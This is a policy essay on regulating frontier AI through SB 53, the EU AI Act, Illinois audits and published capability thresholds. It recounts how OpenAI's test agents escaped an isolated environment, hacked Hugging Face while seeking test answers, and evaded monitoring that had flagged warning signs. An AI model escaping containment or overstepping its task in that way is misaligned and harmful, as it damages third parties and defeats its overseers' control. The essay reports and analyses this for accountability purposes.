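California has sued OpenAI over other conduct. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena, served on 30 September, as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. The state filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

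According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that its testing created a public nuisance. The press accounts of the complaint do not mention SB 53 or the February dispute. A breach of SB 53 could still be relevant to the Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

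Both claims rely on broad standards that a court will have to interpret, and no court has ruled on either. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

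A capability verdict could still help the state in a case like this. The attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Knowledge is often hard to prove, and a signed finding that a model has, or may have, a dangerous capability would be good evidence that the developer knew. This use doesn't require a carefully drafted trigger, since the duty comes from general law. But lawyers who foresee this use may advise their clients to record fewer findings.

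The state is seeking small penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and it has named two OpenAI entities. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court found that each entity committed one violation per incident, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, though courts may count violations differently. But the state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and an order to change OpenAI's practices, whereas the only remedy in SB 53's own enforcement section is a civil penalty. The order would probably matter most to a company of OpenAI's size.

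### When a verdict is false

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) also gives the state a way to challenge a "no". The law forbids frontier developers to say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. It also forbids large frontier developers to make such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt only if they were also reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is not protected.

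A large developer that breaks the ban on false statements faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to follow its own framework, publish a required document or report a critical safety incident. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones are subject to the ban but not to the fine.

Suppose a developer announces that its model is not High in cybersecurity, and a month later criminals use the model to automate attacks on well-defended companies. The announcement was false in the ordinary sense, but if the developer's staff believed it and had run sensible tests, the exception means there is no violation. The state therefore has to investigate how the developer reached its verdict, including what it tested, how hard it tried to elicit the capability, and whether anyone objected. The developer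 may also argue that the statement was true because the victims weren't "reasonably hardened" targets.

A cannot-rule-out finding is even harder to prove false. If GPT-5.3-Codex had been useless to attackers, OpenAI's statement would still have been true, because OpenAI said only that it could not exclude the capability. Its claim that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy is also hard to disprove, since it describes the results of particular tests. Such a claim can still mislead readers who take it to mean that the model lacks the ability, though OpenAI's admission that it had only proxy tests would help its defence.

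It is harder to say what would make a probability false, since no single outcome contradicts it, but a regulator could look at many reports together. Suppose a developer gives 20 models a 10% chance each. If the estimates are right and the cases are independent, the probability that exactly *k* of the models have the capability is

C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* models from 20. On average, two models would have it. Four or more would have it about 13% of the time, which is too often to accuse anybody of anything. Five or more would have it about 4% of the time, so only at five does chance become an unlikely explanation.

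This test misses many bad estimates. If the true chance were 20% per model, twice what the developer reported, five or more models would prove capable only 37% of the time. If it were 30%, this would happen 76% of the time, so a developer that understated the risk threefold would still escape detection about one time in four. The calculation also assumes that somebody eventually learns the truth about all 20 models, which could take years. It further assumes that the models are independent, but successive models from one company share designs and tests. A single mistake could therefore affect several estimates at once, and five models could prove capable without any dishonesty.

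But a regulator can check whether the developer derived the number honestly without waiting for outcomes. If the company's safety team put the chance at 40% and management published 10% without any new evidence, the published figure was misleading when it appeared. US securities law already treats opinions this way. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for stating an opinion it does not hold, or for omitting facts about the basis of an opinion when the omission makes it misleading. No court has decided whether SB 53 works the same way, but its wording permits that reading.

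Evidence for such a case would come from internal documents and staff. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report suspected violations to the attorney general. It also requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

An inquiry into a false "no" would use much the same evidence, because the good-faith exception makes the developer's process decisive there too. Proving a violation therefore takes about the same work whether the developer gave a verdict or an estimate. A verdict does make it easier for a regulator to justify opening an investigation, because a single event can show that a "no" was wrong but not that an estimate of 10% was.

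### Which thresholds bind in law

Because SB 53 makes a published framework binding, developers have written separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under the California law and also serves as the public summary of the safety and security framework required by the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

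There are ordinary reasons for this separation. OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may go beyond legal requirements, use different definitions of catastrophic risk, and cover models regardless of their training compute. A single legal document can also follow the vocabulary of both California and the EU. But once failing to follow a published framework can cost up to $1 million per violation, a developer also has good reason to keep its more ambitious promises in another document.

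In California, OpenAI's duty to comply therefore applies to the tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not to the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework. For cybersecurity, the wording differs only slightly. Tier 2 repeats the definition of High and adds that the model gives substantial help to small organisations, while Tier 3 closely follows the definition of Critical. OpenAI has adopted California's lower bar for catastrophic harm but has barely changed the descriptions of the abilities that are supposed to signal it.

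The two frameworks differ much more in the consequences they attach to a rating. In the Preparedness Framework, a High rating requires particular kinds of protection. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to "appropriate" mitigations and to withholding a model if OpenAI itself judges that the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The document has no counterpart to the misbehaviour rule at issue in February. It covers some internal use, but only where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Most of its tiers for loss of control are labelled exploratory. To make its complaint under this document, the Midas Project would have to argue that OpenAI's mitigations were inappropriate, and a tier verdict would be little help with that.

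The Preparedness Framework may still matter in court. The ban on false statements covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, so a company that advertised safeguards it did not use could be liable even if the promise was voluntary. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also says that the two documents together describe OpenAI's practices, so a lawyer could argue that some of the Preparedness Framework's commitments are part of the legal framework. No court has considered the question. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is undated, so its text doesn't settle which document governed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. In Nolan's account, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not object that critics were using the wrong document.

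A developer can also change the thresholds that bind it. SB 53 requires it to publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a developer to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when needed. OpenAI could have put itself in a much stronger position by rewriting the disputed sentence before the release.

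### Enforcement in Europe

European law depends less on developers' promises because the AI Act itself imposes the duties to assess and reduce risk. A provider's own tiers are evidence of how it has met those duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the law treats as large. The European maximum for a company of that size is roughly fifteen times as high, and it rises with turnover for bigger companies.

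The Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, but it must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. As in California, an honest developer that took reasonable care should therefore avoid a penalty even if its verdict is wrong. Unlike California's attorney general under SB 53, the Commission also has an express power to access the model and check the verdict itself.

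On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to such testing because it exempts research. This is another dispute about whether a duty applies, and a finding that the models were capable of hacking, which nobody doubts, would not resolve it.

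### Rules, standards and drink-driving limits

Legal scholars have long debated when lawmakers should write precise rules and when they should leave courts to interpret a general standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats this as a question of when to work out what the law requires. A speed limit takes effort to set but is easy to apply, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is easy to write but requires a new judgment in every case. Precise rules are therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. Frontier model releases are few and differ from one another, which favours standards for now.

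In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung, Carlier and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend that governments start regulating frontier AI with broad principles, supervise closely how developers meet them, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. This requires regulators with enough expertise to judge developers' choices. California has started to build that expertise by adding in-house AI specialists to the attorney general's office, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

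The best case for definite triggers comes from drink-driving law. Before 1967, British prosecutors had to prove that alcohol had made a driver unfit to drive. The Road Safety Act of that year made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, however well the person drove. Ross (1973), in *Law, Science, and Accidents*, compared monthly casualty figures before and after the change. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights, when many drivers had been drinking, fell by about two-thirds at first, with no comparable fall in commuting hours, when few had. The Act also introduced roadside breath tests and came with heavy publicity, so the fall can't be credited to the limit alone. The effect faded within a few years, which Ross attributed to drivers learning that the police were unlikely to catch them.

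American studies mostly measure what happened when states lowered an existing limit from 0.10% to 0.08%. *Lowering State Legal Blood Alcohol Limits to 0.08%* (Hingson, Heeren and Winter, 1996) pairs each of the first five states to do this with a nearby state that did not. The share of fatal crashes in which a driver with at least 0.08% died fell by 16% relative to the comparison states. This probably overstates the effect of the limit, because in the year California, one of the five, lowered its limit, it also began suspending drunk drivers' licences without waiting for a conviction. Shults and colleagues (2001) reviewed nine studies of 0.08% laws and found a median fall of 7% in alcohol-related deaths. These studies show that a stricter number can save lives, but only the British change provides evidence about replacing a judgment with a number. Its benefit lasted only as long as drivers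 expected enforcement.

Capability verdicts lack most of what made the alcohol limit for drivers work. A blood test measures the quantity named in the law, while a hacking benchmark measures only a proxy for the ability described in a safety framework. Police forces use the same test on very large numbers of drivers, so courts settle the recurring arguments early. Once drivers are over the limit, their duty is simply not to drive. They can't redefine the limit, whereas the developer subject to a capability verdict writes the limit, chooses the test and runs it. A compute threshold is much closer to the alcohol limit.

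## Auditability: what an outside auditor can check

The police officer who breathalyses a driver doesn't work for the driver. Frontier developers mostly test their own models, so many proposals for regulating them add an outside auditor. Advocates of yes-or-no verdicts argue that such verdicts make the auditor's job simpler, because an auditor who receives one can ask four definite questions:

- Did the developer run the test that its framework specifies?
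- Did it report the result correctly?
- Does the verdict follow from the result?
- Are the safeguards that the verdict requires in place?

The first two have little to do with the verdict. A developer that published "15%" would also have run tests and reported results, and an auditor could check them the same way.

### What each check needs

To confirm that a test took place, an auditor needs dated logs, the settings used, and a way to identify which version of the model was tested, because developers keep many versions at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor can correctly clear a well-controlled flagship product and miss a riskier internal model. It suggests that auditors derive a statistical signature from a model's behaviour to confirm that customers are using the model the auditor examined. If the verdict is that a model lacks the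 capability, the auditor also needs records of how the developer tried to elicit it, since a developer can run exactly the named test with a weak set-up and honestly report a low score.

Checking the reported result requires the raw outputs and the ability to rerun tests. An auditor will probably rerun only a sample, and a sample can miss problems. Suppose a developer ran 40 evaluations and misreported four. If the auditor reruns 10 at random, the probability of missing all four is

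C(36, 10) / C(40, 10) ≈ 0.30.

Rerunning 20 reduces it to about 5%. The auditor also needs a complete list of runs, because otherwise the developer could run a test five times and report only the lowest score.

To check that the verdict follows from the measurement, the auditor needs the decision rule, which is fixed in advance and turns an uncertain measurement into a yes or a no. If the rule is a cut-off score, the check takes seconds. OpenAI's framework instead calls for holistic judgment, so an auditor would have to read the Safety Advisory Group's papers and interview its members, and could conclude at most that the group's finding was reasonable.

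To check safeguards, an auditor needs access to the running system as well as documents. The auditor has to see which filters are on, who can copy the model's weights, and whether monitors check actions before they take effect. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could quickly have confirmed that OpenAI's internal monitoring was asynchronous. But the parties disagreed about whether the framework required anything better, and access to the system would not have settled that.

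### Auditing the process and auditing the verdict

These four checks show only whether the company followed its own framework. A company can pass every one and still be wrong about its model. To audit the verdict itself, an outsider has to try to draw out the capability, ideally with as much skill as the people who might misuse it. Success shows that the "no" was wrong, but an auditor who fails is no better placed than the developer to rule the capability out. A yes-or-no verdict gives the auditor a definite claim to test, but it doesn't make the capability any easier to draw out.

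Suppose a developer rates a new model "not High" in cybersecurity. Under one possible framework, a model is High if it solves at least 70% of a fixed set of 200 hacking exercises, averaged over five runs at maximum settings, and the developer reports 61%. Under another, a model is High if an expert panel judges that it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, and the panel has judged that this model doesn't.

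| Auditor's task | Framework with a 70% cut-off | Framework with an expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Re-perform the test | Rerun the exercises and compare the score with 61% | Rerun whatever tests the panel saw |
| Check the report | Compare the raw logs with the published score | Compare the logs with what the panel received, and look for omissions |
| Re-derive the verdict | Confirm that 61 is less than 70 | Impossible; confirm only that a qualified panel met and recorded its reasons |
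| Inspect the safeguards | Nothing extra to inspect, since "not High" requires none | The same |
| Find out whether the verdict is right | New testing beyond the exercises | New testing, or a second panel |

A second panel's disagreement with the original one would be a reason to worry, but it wouldn't show a breach, because the framework required only the original panel's judgment. With the cut-off, the developer would find it hard to dismiss a rerun that scored 74%.

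One verdict is easier to audit than the other because of the written test and the decision rule. The yes-or-no form can't explain the difference, since both verdicts have it. A developer could also promise to apply its High safeguards whenever it estimated the chance of High capability at 10% or more. An auditor could then check that the safeguards matched the estimate, but re-deriving the estimate would be as hard as re-deriving the panel's judgment.

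The frameworks of 2025 mostly resembled the expert-panel version. The Future of Life Institute compared several of them and found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds were mainly qualitative, with no clear mapping to particular tests. xAI did set numerical thresholds, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. But xAI did not tie those numbers to particular safeguards. An auditor could quickly re-derive the verdict, but it would not commit xAI to any specific action that the auditor could then check.

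### How much assurance an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from a larger market for audits, but they are frank about what each level would miss.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
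| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Prompts and outputs, plus a few internal documents | Capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Capabilities that take skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
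| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, all relevant staff and communications | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

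The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. A proper process audit needs level 2, because a level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. In January 2026, the paper projected that level 2 would be practical by mid-2026 and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon. Even the higher costs are small for a company with $500 million in revenue. Skilled people are scarcer than money, and the paper estimates that there are only a few hundred dedicated safety evaluators.

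At level 1, the paper's sample auditor reports finding no evidence, within a three-week evaluation, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor reports having reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. None of the paper's sample conclusions is that a model lacks a capability. The auditor hedges about capability but is confident about the process, which is roughly what we should expect auditors to be able to sign.

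An audit also goes out of date. The paper proposes a deep review, once or twice a year, of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings that change daily. A certificate would lapse when its assumptions stopped holding. For example, a "no" verdict for a model without internet access might need to be reviewed once the developer connected it to the web.

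Someone must also decide which companies to audit. For its own purposes, the paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. It acknowledges that compute and revenue are easier criteria to administer, and suggests that expert regulators could quickly exempt some companies that don't need an audit.

### What Illinois requires, and what California left out

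SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

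The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- the developer's internal controls, in detail;
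- the audit's methods, personnel and conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can request access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too. The state may therefore never see the passage explaining why a verdict was uncertain if it contains trade secrets or security details.

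The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which mainly requires the developer to follow its own framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls the audit relatively modest because it doesn't evaluate a model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate. This is mostly right, but the same section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exception like California's. Read literally, the duty requires the auditor to check whether a published "no" was misleading and, if so, whether the developer had reasonable grounds for it. Auditors may prefer a narrower reading, particularly if they want the developer to hire them again.

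The Illinois rule also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a company that promises only to consult experts is less likely to fail its audit than one with a 70% cut-off. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says nobody could meaningfully audit a commitment that a company "may" seek outside expert input, and it wants developers to publish more concrete frameworks. The Act requires a framework to describe the developer's thresholds but sets no minimum level of precision.

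Industry groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress argued that the audit duty was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill anyway. The objection about standards was reasonable, but agreed standards matter less for checking whether a company kept its own promises than for judging whether its model is dangerous.

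An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have imposed a similar duty by requiring independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Large developers must still disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but a company could presumably comply by saying it used none. New York also dropped an audit requirement while negotiating the RAISE Act.

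*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report argues that California needs a stronger ecosystem of evaluators for this to work. It also lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the law operates for years.

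Oversight under SB 53 has so far relied more on trust than on verification, since the attorney general has no express power to test a model. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that without robust third-party verification the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

California has since moved back towards outside checks. SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028 (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory and have the state set baseline standards for every company (Random Lengths News, *California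 Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If the legislature adopts them, auditors could measure a company against state standards, not just its own promises.

New York has launched a state-run programme in which university scientists will test advanced AI models. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, they can study only what companies disclose publicly. That probably excludes the versions that almost never refuse a request, which a tester would most want when checking a verdict that a model lacks a capability.

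### What outside reviewers have found

The best-known outside reviews of 2025 and 2026 mostly examined a developer's argument that some risk was low, not a yes-or-no capability verdict. A review of gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, came closer to examining a verdict. OpenAI had retrained the model to make it more dangerous and concluded that even this version did not reach the High capability threshold. Outside experts critiqued drafts of the risk assessment and made recommendations.

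METR has published several reviews of reports by Anthropic. The earliest, from October 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work. METR saw the report with and without redactions, obtained further evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). The public can't make that judgment for itself. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

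In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in multiple places. Its main disagreement was about how reliably Anthropic's alignment testing would detect a problem.

Anthropic had argued that there was a "very low" risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May, in its harshest finding, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. An updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, repeats the finding. The claim may still be true, but METR was able to check whether it followed from the evidence even though it was stated in degrees. This is fairly strong evidence that auditors don't need a yes-or-no verdict to find fault.

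All of these reviews depended on the developer's cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Other companies could decline, and even Anthropic's reviews are optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when the blogger Zvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

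Relying on a developer for access and computing power also gives an evaluator reason to soften its conclusions. The Next Web reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and that METR ran it with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The May review shows that METR will still criticise a company that gives it access, but outsiders cannot tell what evaluators leave out.

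### Certifying a poor test

Critics of compliance audits fear that auditors will tick boxes and certify that a company correctly ran a bad test. The certificate could do harm if readers took "the developer followed its framework" to mean "the model is safe". Brundage and colleagues share the concern about box-ticking but also warn of the opposite problem, loose standards that let companies shop for a lenient auditor.

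Defenders reply that critics can attack a written test and press for a better one more easily than they can attack an unexplained judgment. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests partly support this. The company published their weaknesses and later retired two tests that had become too easy, but on its own timetable. An Illinois auditor can recommend improvements to a developer's compliance procedures, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to accept them. Outsiders also can't criticise a test that the developer keeps secret.

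*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors choose their own measures and criteria for success, and fix them before seeing any results. A public oversight body, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies, could have another auditor repeat some of the work with the same access. This would largely answer the box-ticking objection. It would also mean auditing the verdict itself, which is slower and more expensive, and a yes-or-no label does little to simplify that work.

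An auditor who finds a problem still needs someone to act on it. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, where auditors have had much longer to learn the work.

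## Public accountability: holding companies to thresholds they published

Publicity is one accountability tool that already exists. Once a company has published a capability threshold and said what it will do when a model reaches it, anyone can ask whether a particular model has reached the threshold and whether the company has kept its promise, with no need for legal powers. Both are yes-or-no questions, so if the company replies only with a general statement about taking safety seriously, a reporter can write that it didn't answer. If the company had only promised to be responsible, nobody would notice that the same statement left anything unanswered.

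Holding a company to a threshold it published makes the company answerable, meaning that other people can expect an explanation from it. The company is sanctioned only if it loses something, such as money, customers or permission to sell. One often happens without the other, since a company can explain itself at length and lose nothing, and a court can fine a company that never explained anything.

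Public accountability also depends on outsiders knowing something about the model, but the developer usually has nearly all the evidence, especially when it hasn't released the model and no customer has tried it. In July 2026, outsiders learned about one unreleased model because it attacked another company.

### The Hugging Face breach and the Critical question

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few of its staff used. It ran both as software agents in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. It left out the safeguards in customers' versions to measure the models' full ability. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16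 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. If either that model or the research model was Critical, the company's promise to halt further development applied. The promise covered the research model even though it was internal, because the Critical rule in the Preparedness Framework applies to models under development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

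Four days after the disclosure, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the research model met the criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have Critical-standard safeguards in place before going further. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the answer was "yes" on a plain reading of the definition, because the model had worked by itself over a weekend, trying different routes and chaining several unknown flaws together. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

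OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the Critical level. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

Wildeford's remark suggests why OpenAI had little reason to answer. Answering "yes" would have triggered the promised halt, and answering "no" would have made it public that a model could escape OpenAI's own test environment, hack another company and still fall short of the level at which OpenAI had promised to stop. The silence was visible, as advocates of published thresholds would predict, but it also left OpenAI better off than either answer would have.

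The wording gave OpenAI a partial defense. One of the two routes to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels". Johnston himself pointed out that this might require a more severe flaw than the breach involved, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. On a looser reading, the phrase means only that the model can exploit more than trivial flaws.

But the severity phrase does not apply to the other route, which covers novel attack strategies. The open questions there are whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, whether the strategy was new, and whether "solve this exercise" counts as a broad goal when nobody asked for an attack on anyone. OpenAI itself later came closest to conceding that the target was hardened.

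In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed autonomous agents can work together and "successfully attack hardened production environments", and that organisations should stop assuming sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. These statements are very close to the definition of Critical. Yet the report contains no finding on whether either model met that definition, and it mentions the Preparedness Framework only once, in describing the Safety Advisory Group's role.

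OpenAI did explain much else. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The staff on call traced it to the hacking tests but advised that nobody needed to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals, and OpenAI admitted that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. These disclosures are a real form of accountability, and embarrassing for the company, but they don't answer the question that the threshold had allowed people to ask.

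OpenAI came closest to answering in two announcements about Astra, a later model that was not involved in the breach. On 7 August, it said that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, but did not say whether "previous models" included the research model. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, described Astra as the first model OpenAI was designating as Critical, so the company had never given the research model that label. Outsiders still can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group judged the research model to be below Critical or never made a finding.

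OpenAI says it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives anyway, on 25 July, the day Nolan's article appeared. So the missing verdict may have made little difference to events that week. A verdict would have mattered more afterwards, because a Critical label comes with a published condition for resuming development. Without that label, OpenAI could set the conditions as it went.

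The breach also revived the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI had said that it didn't have to apply certain protections against misbehaviour because the model lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston told Nolan that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had such autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. Part of the answer, according to the technical report, is that OpenAI's automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning had concentrated on staff using models for coding, not on research tests like those in which the breach occurred. The monitoring system OpenAI had built by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. OpenAI could still argue that the disputed rule applies only to large-scale internal use, which this model never had. But because OpenAI had recorded a "no" in February, critics had a specific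 verdict to return to.

The sanctions OpenAI may face have little to do with the threshold. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's lawsuit alleges the company missed or ignored signs of escaping agents after assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. A court can find these general assurances misleading without deciding what "Critical" means. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two days after the disclosure, without waiting for a verdict on the threshold, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the breach as an example.

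### Anthropic and the "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic had the longest experience with published thresholds when it dropped its strongest commitment to them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model passed a certain capability level. It defined the lower levels in detail and left level 4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in later. Under the policy, Anthropic might also have had to pause, even if no other company did, if it couldn't provide the required protection. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

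Anthropic (2026) gave an unusually frank account of what its thresholds had and hadn't achieved. It said they had worked inside the company. To meet level 3, which mainly concerns help with chemical and biological weapons, staff built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers, and the company activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic says the approach helped shape the laws in California, New York and Europe. It's hard to know how much of this would have happened without Anthropic, but the claim about its own filters is specific and plausible.

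Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly failed, and one reason it gives is that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models came to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

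If a company can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, that can be a good reason for the company to act, but it is a weak argument for anyone else to. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the line, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It could do so because it was spending its own money and needed nobody else's agreement. A government considering imposing costs on a whole industry will want stronger evidence.

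Ambiguity only partly explains why Anthropic dropped the commitment. If doubt had been the only problem, the company could have kept treating it as a "yes". Anthropic also points to a political climate hostile to regulation and to requirements at the higher levels that no company could easily meet alone. To illustrate the difficulty of those requirements, it cites a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Both problems would remain even if a test could quickly settle the capability question.

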